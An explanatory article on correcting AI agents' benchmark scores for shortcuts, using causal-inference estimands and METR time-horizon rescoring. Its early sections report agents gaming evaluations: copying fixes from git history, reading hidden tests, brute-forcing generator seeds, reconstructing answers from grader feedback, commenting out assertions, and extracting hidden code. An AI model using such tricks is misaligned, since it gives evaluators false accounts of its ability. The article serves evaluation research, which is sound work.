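# Estimating what an AI agent would have scored without a shortcut

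## How shortcuts enter an agent's benchmark score

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps. Developers and outside evaluators compare agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic marking. Agents sometimes pass a task by taking a shortcut its designers did not mean to reward, such as copying a published fix or reading the tests that will mark their work. This raises the score without any improvement in the skill it is supposed to measure. The several methods researchers have for estimating an agent's score without the shortcut all depend on knowing where in the benchmark the shortcut became available.

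### From task to score

A task consists of an instruction, a starting environment (files, programs, perhaps a network connection) and a criterion of success. The harness is the software that runs the agent on the task. It passes the instruction to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. It also determines which files the agent can open, whether the agent can reach the internet and how much time it has. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) splits this software into an agent harness, which lets the model act, and an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the whole test. On this account, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a model and its agent harness together.

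During each run, the harness records a trace, which is the sequence of the agent's messages, actions and observations. At the end, the agent submits its work, such as edited code or a written answer. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, then decides whether the run passes. Most coding benchmarks use the pass rate, the share of runs that pass, as their main score. Agents behave differently from run to run, so careful evaluators run the agent on each task several times.

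SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has all these parts in a simple form. It contains 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories, according to the research group Epoch AI. The agent gets the repository from before the maintainers merged the fix, plus the text of the issue reporting the bug. The verifier runs two sets of tests, which OpenAI says the model does not see. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, and catches repairs that break something else. The result depends only on the final state of the code, not on how the agent got there.

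### A pass from the repository history

Every bug in such a benchmark has a known fix, because the benchmark's builders made each task from one. The fix is often easier to find than they intended. The version-control program git stores a repository's history in a hidden directory as a series of commits, each recording exactly which lines somebody changed. To set up a task, the harness resets the files to the commit before the fix, but this does not delete the later commits. The Center for AI Safety found this fault in the original setup for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the setup reset the files and left the full history in place.

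*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reproduces the commands from one run by Composer 2.5, a coding model made by Cursor. The agent found the maintainers' fix among the later commits and displayed the changed lines with `git show`. It then ran `git cherry-pick` to apply that commit to the current files. A verifier that runs the maintainers' tests will normally pass the maintainers' own fix. On a benchmark of 731 tasks, that pass adds 0.14 of a percentage point to the score, the same as a fix the agent worked out itself.

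SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later commits from their environment images. But the fix is usually also on the public web, and an agent can get the idea of looking for it by accident. Jain describes a task built from a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line data tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq already on the machine was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the issue, which pushed it towards searching for the solution.

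### Kinds of exposure

The leftover history is an exposure, meaning information or control that the benchmark leaves within the agent's reach and that can raise the score without the intended work. An agent takes a shortcut when it uses an exposure to obtain or improve a score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks and sorted exposures into five kinds by where each one enters the path from task to score.

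The shortcut found most often was a published answer. One SWE-bench Pro task asks for an import feature in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, and the task's identifier contains the hash of the public commit that added the feature. The agent cloned the public repository, searched its history for that commit and checked out the finished files. An agent can sometimes use a published answer without searching for it. A task in AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, asks for a sorting network on 16 inputs with as few comparators as possible. The 60-comparator network that the task names as optimal is public. The agent wrote it down and received full marks, and its trace shows no sign of a search.

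A benchmark can also leak answers through hidden files that the agent is able to read. For a task on Ansible, an automation tool, the container held both the finished code and the hidden tests. The agent extracted the tests, ran them, and confirmed that its source files matched the finished versions byte for byte.

Predictable task generators are harder to notice. Many benchmarks generate their data from a seed, a number that determines everything the generator produces. Shao and colleagues give a constructed example in which a program must learn by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. The agent's code tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round's data, then chose the best option in every later round. It scored a perfect 1.0 without accessing any private files, compared with about 0.4 for an honest strategy.

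When a benchmark lets an agent submit repeatedly, the feedback can reveal the answers. In one task from the benchmark EdgeBench, the verifier returned an error figure for each test case, and the agent used those figures to reconstruct the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions.

Scoring faults can give an agent credit for work it didn't do. An agent on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, was supposed to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without submitting anything, but the harness gave it full marks.

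Of 352 traces with misleading scores, Shao and colleagues attributed 303 to published answers, 36 to hidden files, 7 to predictable generators, 6 to faulty scoring and none to feedback. These proportions shouldn't be taken as typical, because most of the traces come from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific research questions whose source papers are online. The rarer kinds are also harder to detect, since the submitted code can look ordinary. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how exposed benchmarks are to shortcuts more generally. Their automated attacker reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

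An exposure affects the score only if it earns the agent credit. On another AutoLab task, involving a database operation called a hash join, the expected results were in a readable directory and the agent could have returned them directly, but it wrote a real hash join instead. In the WildClawBench case, by contrast, the score was wrong even though the agent had exploited nothing. An audit therefore has to establish separately what the agent could access, what it did with that access and whether the verifier gave credit for the result.

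### CAISI's definition and rates

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, uses a broader term, evaluation cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define it as a model exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure" and how the task is implemented, so that its solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". The definition does not depend on the model's state of mind. NIST's *Background*, a companion page from CAISI's parent institute, says that violating the evaluator's intent is what matters, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

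CAISI divides cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, as Composer 2.5 did. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automated scoring to get a high score without doing what the task intended. Solution contamination differs from training contamination, where the answers were in the model's training data. An agent can look up an answer during the run even if the benchmark was released after the model.

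Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's stored traces, which they call logs, with an AI analysis tool. They give the following rates of successful cheating as lower bounds:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Category | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles with a secret string, or flag, to find) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
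| SWE-bench Verified | Commented out assertion checks to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server by flooding it, without using the vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These numbers are small, but they combine models that behaved very differently. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once each on 498 tasks, producing 2,490 logs. All five cases of gaming the tests came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a rate of 1% for that model, and both cases of looking up newer code came from o3. On CVE-Bench, the cases were concentrated in a few tasks with loopholes that several models found independently.

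The rates are lower bounds because human reviewers confirmed every case the tool found, but nobody knows how many it missed. They are also shares of all logs, including failed runs, whereas judging how far to trust a score requires the share of passes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that share for 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Counting only passes explains just part of the difference from CAISI's 0.3%. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure. The choice of models also matters, since only o3 and GPT-5 ever got a Cybench flag by searching online in CAISI's logs, whereas all but one of the models Kouremetis tested cheated or tried to.

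CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Agents often tried to guess Cybench flags but never succeeded, and some edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which the scoring system restores before it marks the work. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave agents unseen coding problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems, first in the repository history and then across the whole file system. Those attempts could not have raised any score, but a count of cheating may well include them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts every deliberate attempt that the agent carried out, even one that it later reversed or that the environment blocked.

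In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the report is right, new scores would involve fewer shortcuts, but the scores already on leaderboards would remain uncorrected.

### Answers the agent finds and answers the harness supplies

So far the agent has done the finding. On public leaderboards, though, outside companies often submit their own agent harnesses, and a harness can hand the model the answer before it starts. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has had both problems. Its maintainers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a loophole, most often by finding solutions on the internet. They keep the word cheating for a submitter who alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or feeds the agent information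 about specific tasks. (CAISI's "cheating" is thus mostly Terminal-Bench's "reward hacking".)

Two agents were plainly supplied with answers. OB-1, from the company OpenBlock, carried encrypted solutions inside its own program file. Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests during setup, which the company says was an accident. The maintainers removed both from the leaderboard. ForgeCode is harder to classify. Its agent begins each run by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers listed this as cheating but applied their penalty for reward hacking, setting those runs to zero and leaving the rest of the submission unchanged.

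Auditors now label the two levels separately. Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks, hosts a set of 1,000 Terminal-Bench traces for testing AI judges. Most of the traces came from DebugML, a team that has catalogued patterns of cheating by agents. The set contains 469 traces with harness-level cheating and 373 with task-level reward hacking. Because this is a test set for judges, these counts don't measure how often either happens on the leaderboard.

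What an estimate can describe depends on whether the model found the answer or the harness supplied it. If the model found it, an evaluator can block the route it used without changing the model or the harness. If the harness supplied it, the evaluator has to change the harness, which is part of the agent being scored, so the estimate describes a modified agent. A trace can also be misleading in this second case, because a model that opens a file in its own setup folder and follows it is behaving normally.

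### Why finding the shortcut does not settle the score

Suppose an auditor reads the Composer 2.5 trace and correctly concludes that the agent copied the fix. Someone choosing a coding agent still wants to know whether the agent would have repaired the bug if the history had been empty. It might have done so within minutes or never, and the trace provides no evidence about this after the point where the agent found the commit.

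The observed score is the score the benchmark reported, shortcuts included. The counterfactual score is what the same agent would have scored on the same tasks without the shortcut. The inflation gap is the observed score minus the counterfactual score. A flagged pass is a passing run that an audit judges to have used a shortcut. It adds to the gap only to the extent that the agent would have failed without the shortcut. For example, if the agent would have passed the task 70% of the time anyway, the flagged pass adds 0.3 of a pass to the gap.

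Weaker forms of help make this even harder. CAISI found runs in which Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at later commits in the SWE-bench Verified history, including one that changed tests related to the bug the model was fixing, but found none in which it looked at the fix itself. Those tests may or may not have helped it.

In Shao and colleagues' audit, an AI judge decides only whether a shortcut earned credit. To estimate how much the shortcut raised the score, they require a second score on the same task without it, from a rerun or some other defensible comparison. They had one in only five cases, and for two of those they relied on EdgeBench's published figures.

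## What "the score without the shortcut" can mean

A score "without the shortcut" may mean that the evaluator removed the leaked answer, told the agent not to use it, gave a zero to every run that used it, or excluded those runs. These procedures measure different quantities, and their scores for the same agent can differ by tens of points. Statisticians call the exact quantity they want to estimate the estimand, and they try to define it before choosing a method.

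### Two results for every task

Such definitions are usually written in terms of potential outcomes. Rubin writes in *Dealing with Multivariate Outcomes in Studies for Causal Effects* that Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and that he himself extended it to non-randomised studies in 1974. Every patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the drug and Y(0) without it. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). But each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both outcomes. Rubin (2006) calls this the fundamental problem in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*.

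On a benchmark, the task corresponds to the patient and the exposure to the drug. Y(1) is the agent's result on the task when the exposure is available, and Y(0) is its result when the exposure is absent, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure. Composer 2.5 passed by copying the fix, so Y(1) was 1, but Y(0) is unknown.

Unlike doctors, evaluators can reset the files and run the agent on the same task again. But the model's output varies from run to run, so the new run will differ from the old one in more than the one thing they changed. It is therefore better to treat each task as having two pass probabilities, one with the exposure and one without. Evaluators can estimate both by running the agent repeatedly under each condition. The inflation gap is the average difference between the two probabilities over all the tasks.

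*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) applied this design to training contamination. Singh built 2,048 small database and Python problems, each with four possible values. The correct value was an arbitrary private fact that nobody could work out from the problem. For each model and programming domain, Singh trained two copies, giving each the private facts for a different half of the problems. Every problem therefore had an exposed and an unexposed result, from copies with the same amount of training. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points.

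Both results come from the same problem, so differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. However, Singh's design leaves out the hardest part of the question about agents, which is whether an agent that copied a bug fix could have written one itself. In Singh's design, a model without the private fact could only guess, and the unexposed copies scored about 25%, as expected.

### The Mislead gap

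Shao and colleagues' audit puts the same difference into a formula:

G = S_exploit − S_intended

S_exploit is the score the agent got through the shortcut, and S_intended is the score on the same task without the shortcut. Shao and colleagues call G the Mislead gap. S_intended can come from a rerun on a repaired version of the task, an ablation (removing one exposure and keeping everything else the same), a paired comparison published by the benchmark's developers, or a baseline without access to the source of the answer.

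The formula doesn't define "without", and its meaning differs between these comparisons. For the WildClawBench run that earned full marks for an empty submission, Shao and colleagues rescored the submission after checking whether it was valid. S_intended is then the score this particular run deserved, which is zero. In another case, an agent had to work out which variables cause which, and the data generator gave the answer away by listing causes before their effects. The comparison there used data in shuffled order, so S_intended is a score from a changed environment. The WildClawBench gap is the largest possible, but it doesn't show that the agent was unable to summarise a chapter, which it might have done on a second attempt with a working scorer.

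G also describes individual cases, not a whole benchmark. To calculate the inflation gap from case-level gaps, an evaluator needs the number of runs that used a shortcut and the average gap among those runs.

S_exploit concerns whether the agent uses an exposure, but an ablation changes whether the exposure is available. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with programmes that encourage a behaviour. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* treats following a breastfeeding programme and starting to breastfeed as separate exposures. Random assignment to the programme can help to estimate the effect of following it, but this method fails for the effect of starting to breastfeed. In a benchmark, an exposure can affect a run even if the agent never benefits from it, for instance by leading the agent into a long and fruitless search. Removing the exposure then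 changes more than the passes obtained through the shortcut.

Finally, "intended" has a clear meaning only if people agree on which skill the task tests, and they dispute this where looking things up is part of the job.

### One hundred tasks, several scores

Drug regulators have dealt with a very similar problem. Suppose a patient in a trial of a new painkiller takes a second painkiller because the first isn't working. The pain score at the end of the trial then reflects both drugs. ICH, the international council that harmonises the rules for testing medicines, covers such cases in its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually cited as E9(R1). The addendum uses the term intercurrent event for something that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists. A shortcut is an intercurrent event because it happens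 during the run and changes what the pass means.

ICH describes several strategies for handling intercurrent events, and each corresponds to a different question. A made-up example shows how much the answers can differ. An agent attempts 100 tasks once each and passes 80. An audit correctly finds that it used a shortcut in 40 of those passes, so the other 40 are clean. Suppose we also know that the agent could have solved 25 of the 40 shortcut tasks without the shortcut, although a real auditor would not know this. Assume also that removing the exposures would not change the results on the remaining 60 tasks.

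**Every pass counts.** The analyst uses the final measurement whether or not the event happened, which ICH calls the treatment policy strategy. The score is therefore the observed 80. This number is sensible for someone who will use the agent where the same exposures exist and doesn't care how the work gets done.

**The exposure does not exist.** Under a hypothetical strategy, we estimate what the outcome would have been if the event had not occurred. Without the exposures, the agent would have passed the 40 clean tasks and 25 of the others, for a score of 65. This is what "counterfactual score" usually means. Someone who wants an agent to repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet needs this number.

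**The exposure exists but the agent refrains.** This is also a hypothetical strategy, but with a different scenario. ICH warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the medication might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. Similarly, an agent can fail to copy a fix because none is available or because it chooses not to use one that is. An agent that refrains may spend time deciding which files are off limits, or avoid searches that the rules allow. It may also have seen the answer before deciding not to use it. The score would be 65 only if none of this affected it.

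It is also hard to make an agent refrain from using a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one condition, the prompt tells agents to improve their results without relying on contamination or privileged test information, to discard any improvement they suspect came from such a source, and to report the problem. A separate experiment required agents to record whether each of their experiments was valid. The rate of reward hacking was 55.6% without this requirement (35 of 63) and 56.3% with it (40 of 71). The samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but an evaluator can't assume that an agent will refrain just because it was asked to think about validity. Adding an instruction also changes the agent's prompt, so the score is for a slightly different set-up.

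**Shortcut runs earn nothing.** ICH's composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. For example, a patient who stops taking a drug because of its side effects might count as a treatment failure. If shortcut runs count as failures, the agent scores 40. Terminal-Bench's maintainers applied this rule when they set ForgeCode's affected runs to zero. The rule requires no guess about what the agent would otherwise have done. ICH wants a failing score to reflect a real lack of benefit to the patient. The score of 40 is a fair count of how often the agent passed by the intended route, but it is too low as an estimate of ability because the agent could have solved 25 of the tasks scored as zero.

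**The score covers only tasks without a shortcut.** The evaluator drops the 40 shortcut runs and reports 40 passes out of 60, or 66.7%. This resembles ICH's principal stratum strategy, which restricts the question to subjects in whom the event would, or would not, occur. The comparison can mislead, and the reason depends on which kinds of task the evaluator dropped.

In another case with the same traces, passes and flags, the agent could have solved only 10 of the 40 shortcut tasks without the shortcut.

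| What the score describes | ICH strategy | If 25 of the 40 were solvable | If 10 of the 40 were solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass counts | Treatment policy | 80 | 80 |
| The exposure does not exist | Hypothetical | 65 | 50 |
| The agent refrains | Hypothetical | 65, if refraining has no side effects | 50, if refraining has no side effects |
| Shortcut runs earn nothing | Composite | 40 | 40 |
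| Only tasks without a shortcut count | Resembles principal stratum | 40 of 60 | 40 of 60 |

Both hypothetical scores fall by 15 points. The other scores don't change because they depend only on recorded results and flags, not on what the agent could have done. If C is the number of clean passes, F the number of flagged passes and r the share of flagged passes that the agent would have earned anyway, the counterfactual score on 100 tasks is C + rF. An audit can supply C and F, but estimating r requires further evidence or an assumption. In the example, r is 0.625 in the first version and 0.25 in the second.

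In the first version, the 66.7% from dropping runs is close to the true counterfactual score of 65 only by luck. The two would match exactly if the agent could have solved the shortcut tasks at the same rate as the others, or about 27 of the 40. An agent that turns to shortcuts mainly when it is stuck would solve far fewer of them.

ICH also has a "while on treatment" strategy, which uses only measurements from before the event. It isn't useful in a pass-or-fail example, but it could suit a benchmark that gives partial credit for the stages an agent finished before taking the shortcut.

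An evaluator can treat different events differently. For example, it would be reasonable to score an empty submission as zero and ask the hypothetical question about a copied fix. ICH advises choosing the estimand to fit the question, not the available data. If no one can reliably estimate the preferred quantity, ICH allows that the treatment policy result may be more acceptable for decisions, but recommends presenting the preferred estimate alongside it, with its limitations. It also suggests reporting how many patients took additional medication. The equivalent for a leaderboard would be "80, of which 40 by shortcut", which is far more informative than 80 alone.

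### Four types of task

The hidden fact in the example concerns how each task would turn out under both conditions. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002 that analysts should group subjects in this way, by their potential results under both treatments together, and called the groups principal strata. The treatment can't move a subject from one stratum to another, because the stratum already includes what would happen either way. With two conditions and a pass or a failure in each, there are four types of task:

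| Type of task | With the exposure | Without it | If 25 were solvable | If 10 were solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved either way | Pass | Pass | 65 | 50 |
| Solved only with the shortcut | Pass | Fail | 15 | 30 |
| Solved neither way | Fail | Fail | 20 | 20 |
| Solved only without it | Fail | Pass | 0 | 0 |

The observed score is the number of tasks the agent solves both with and without the shortcut, plus the number it solves only with the shortcut. The counterfactual score is the number it solves both ways, plus the number it solves only without the shortcut. The inflation gap is the number solved only with the shortcut minus the number solved only without it, which is 15 in the first version and 30 in the second.

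Strictly speaking, Frangakis and Rubin group subjects by an intermediate event, such as survival or, here, taking a shortcut, and then compare the main outcome within a group, whereas the table groups tasks by the main outcome. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, calls this kind of grouping a partition by response type and counts it as one of four meanings that researchers give to "principal strata". In medicine, the corresponding types have names such as "always healthy", "responders", "doomed" and "hurt".

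In the "hurt" type, an available answer makes the agent fail a task it would otherwise have passed. The agent might copy a fix from the wrong version of the code, or use up its time looking for one. Gui found that nearly every model searched for leaked answers even where there were none. If 5 of the 20 failures in the first version were tasks the agent would have passed with nothing to search for, the counterfactual score would be 70 and the gap would be 10.

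Medical researchers often assume that this type doesn't exist. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* does so for a telecare trial because telecare is unlikely to cause anyone's death. This assumption, called monotonicity, makes some results easy to interpret. For agents with fixed results, it implies that a task passed in a sealed environment (one where the evaluator has closed all known exposures) would be solved either way, and that a task failed with the exposure present would be solved neither way. A flagged pass remains ambiguous because the task may be one the agent would solve either way or only with the shortcut. Telling these apart with real data is a separate problem.

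The types also show how an evaluator can go wrong by keeping only the clean runs. Rubin gives a deliberately extreme medical example. One fifth of patients would survive with or without a treatment, and the treatment raises their average quality-of-life score from 700 to 900. Another two fifths would survive only with the treatment, with an average score of 600. A further fifth would survive only without it, with an average of 800, and the rest would die either way. Among the observed survivors, treated patients average 700 and untreated patients 750. The treatment appears to reduce quality of life because the two groups of survivors are different mixtures of patients, even though it adds 200 points for those who would survive either way.

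A leaderboard of clean runs can mislead in the same way. Suppose a second agent attempts the same 100 tasks and would also score 65 without the exposures. It takes shortcuts on 30 tasks, of which it could have solved only 5 without them. It therefore passes 60 of the other 70, so its score on clean runs is 86%, against 67% for the original agent. The agents are equally able, but the second one's shortcuts remove more of its likely failures from the count. Each percentage is correct for the tasks it covers, but the two sets of tasks differ.

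A similar doubt applies to one of Shao and colleagues' gaps. They say the Frontier Science gap, 0.447, compares runs on the same tasks with and without the source paper. But it also equals the difference between the average score of traces that closely match the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining traces (0.403). If the gap comes from those two groups, it compares runs sorted by what the agent did, and the runs that copied may have differed in other ways.

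Statisticians disagree about how useful principal strata are. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that they describe an unknown part of the population, which may be tiny or empty, and that estimating effects within them requires assumptions no real experiment could refute. At a panel reported in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen made a similar point about people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine: "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra defended the approach, which he had used as a primary strategy in a major vaccine trial. Tchetgen Tchetgen was less worried about trials in which the control group has no access to the treatment. A sealed environment is close to that case, because the agent has no access to the shortcut.

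Repeated runs also help, but they don't fully solve the problem. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with the exposure and 50% of the time without it. The inflation gap on that task is 0.2, whatever the types are. The share of attempts that would succeed either way could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and more runs can't narrow that range because no attempt takes place under both conditions. A corrected score needs only the two pass rates, so this uncertainty doesn't affect it, but it does matter to anyone who wants to say that the agent would have earned a particular flagged pass anyway. Pearl complains that researchers estimate effects within principal strata without explaining why those effects matter. Here the types help show what a score contains, but the score doesn't depend on sorting every task into a type.

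### When "without" has several versions

So far we have treated Y(0) as a single result for each task. The consistency assumption justifies this. Under this assumption, if the exposure really is absent from a run, the result we observe is the Y(0) in the definition of the gap, so it doesn't matter how the exposure came to be absent.

*Extending the sufficient component cause model* presents this as half of a broader condition that Rubin named the stable unit treatment value assumption. The other half is that one subject's treatment doesn't affect another subject's outcome. For benchmarks, this means that an exposure in one task must not affect the result of another. Using a fresh environment for each task usually ensures this, but a harness that lets the agent keep notes between tasks might not, because a trick discovered on one task could help on the next.

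The requirement that "without" have a single meaning is harder to meet. An evaluator who wants to put a published bug fix out of reach could delete the later commits from the repository, block the website that hosts the code, or cut off the internet. Deleting the commits leaves the fix on the web, so an agent may find it by that route instead. Cutting off the internet blocks both routes, but the agent also loses documentation and software packages that it was allowed to use. Suppose that in the first version of the 100-task example, the agent could solve 25 of the 40 shortcut tasks with just the fixes unavailable, but 18 with no internet connection. The score "without the shortcut" would then be 65 or 58, before counting any losses on the other 60 tasks.

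Epidemiologists have argued about the same issue with obesity. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* quotes the argument that studies of body mass index (BMI) and mortality violate consistency, because people can reach the same BMI through diet, exercise or surgery, and the means may affect how long they live. On this view, the question "what if this person had a lower BMI?" is incomplete until someone specifies the intervention. Judea Pearl defends the opposing view on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), arguing that consistency is a theorem about counterfactuals and can't fail. He says it only seems to fail when people confuse the imagined condition with the practical step that brings it about. Practical steps have side effects, and the analyst has to allow for them.

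The 58 means different things under the two views. If the intervention defines the question, 58 correctly answers "how would this agent do with no internet connection?" and 65 answers a different question. If the question is simply how the agent would do with the fixes out of reach, 58 is a biased estimate of 65, and the missing documentation explains the error. The second reading, which is Pearl's, fits better when the agent will have internet access in its real work, because the loss of documentation is then an accident of the test. For an agent that will work on an isolated network, 58 is the more relevant score. On either reading, a corrected score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports exactly what they removed and what else the agent lost as a result.

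## Rescoring recorded runs as failures, successes or missing data

The easiest way to correct a score is to use the recorded traces and results to flag the runs that used a shortcut, then change how those runs count. The evaluator can count a flagged run as a failure, leave it as a success, or drop it from the data. This requires no new runs and no changes to the environment, so there is no risk of removing documentation or packages along with the shortcut. But each rule requires an assumption about how the flagged runs would have ended without the shortcut, which nobody observed.

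### What each rule assumes

For an agent with C clean passes and F flagged passes in N runs, the counterfactual score is (C + rF)/N, where r is again the unknown share of flagged passes that the agent would have earned without the shortcut. Each rule implies a value for r.

Counting flagged runs as failures sets r to 0. Only if someone reads the result as an estimate of ability does this assume that the agent could not have solved any of those tasks honestly. Counting flagged runs as successes sets r to 1 and assumes that the shortcut never made a difference. Dropping them sets r to C/(N − F), the pass rate on the remaining runs, and assumes that the agent would have done as well honestly on the tasks where it took shortcuts as on the others.

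Whether cheated runs are counted as failures, counted as successes or dropped hardly matters when shortcuts are rare. CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, so the three scores would differ by at most a third of a percentage point. The choice matters more in Kouremetis's hacking tests, where about 15% of runs passed by cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5% counting those runs as successes, and it would be about 31% dropping them and 26% counting them as failures.

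### The 50% time horizon

The rules can produce scores that differ much more when the headline figure is not a pass rate. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, reports a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed this measure, defining the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, which is usually several times less.

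METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as:

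log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time and p is the probability that the agent passes a task of that length. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which equals α when t is one unit of time and falls by β each time t doubles. It is zero at p = 0.5, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families, because similar tasks tend to produce similar results.

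A made-up agent shows how rescoring affects such a curve. The agent makes ten runs on one-hour tasks, with nine clean passes and one failure. It also makes ten runs on 16-hour tasks, with three clean passes, three failures and four flagged passes. Because there are only two task lengths, the curve goes exactly through both pass rates.

| Flagged runs that would have passed anyway | Pass rate at 16 hours | 50% time horizon | Equivalent rule |
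|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 30% | 7.4 hours | Count as failures |
| 1 of 4 | 40% | 10.4 hours | |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 16 hours | Drop |
| 3 of 4 | 60% | 30 hours | |
| 4 of 4 | 70% | 91 hours | Count as successes |

Each additional pass moves the horizon further than the one before. Passes on long tasks raise the far end of the curve, which flattens it and makes β smaller, and a nearly flat curve doesn't reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. The 91-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the agent never attempted a task close to that length.

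### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on its suite of software tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task disallows. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

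METR normally looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to rescore. Its standard practice is to count them as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it published the results under all three rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
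| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Beyond 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The model's ranking also depends on how cheating runs are scored. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) and Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) if those runs count as failures, and far above both if they count as successes.

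Dropping the cheating runs gives a very wide interval, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. If the model cheats in all six runs on a task, dropping them removes the task. This left METR with no data on several of its informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. The shorter tasks can't replace them, because a strong agent passes most short tasks, and those results help little in estimating the length at which it starts to fail. Many slopes then fit the data about equally well, including some that are almost flat.

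METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Dropping the cheating runs or counting them as successes gives estimates well above 16 hours, where METR regards its suite as unreliable. The 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, but it depends on how well METR detected the cheating and on the decision to give it no credit. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

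Cheating accounts for only part of the uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is proportionally wider than the one for GPT-5.6 Sol when cheating runs count as failures. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the width to the small number of very long tasks, human times that are often guesses, and a task suite that the best models have nearly exhausted. Judging by the title of METR's update of 20 November 2026, the next models were no easier to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled it *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

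### Why the dropped runs are not a random sample

Dropping flagged runs treats them as missing data, and whether that is safe depends on why they are missing. If shortcuts occurred at random, the remaining runs would be a fair sample, and dropping the flagged ones would only make the estimate less precise. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random.

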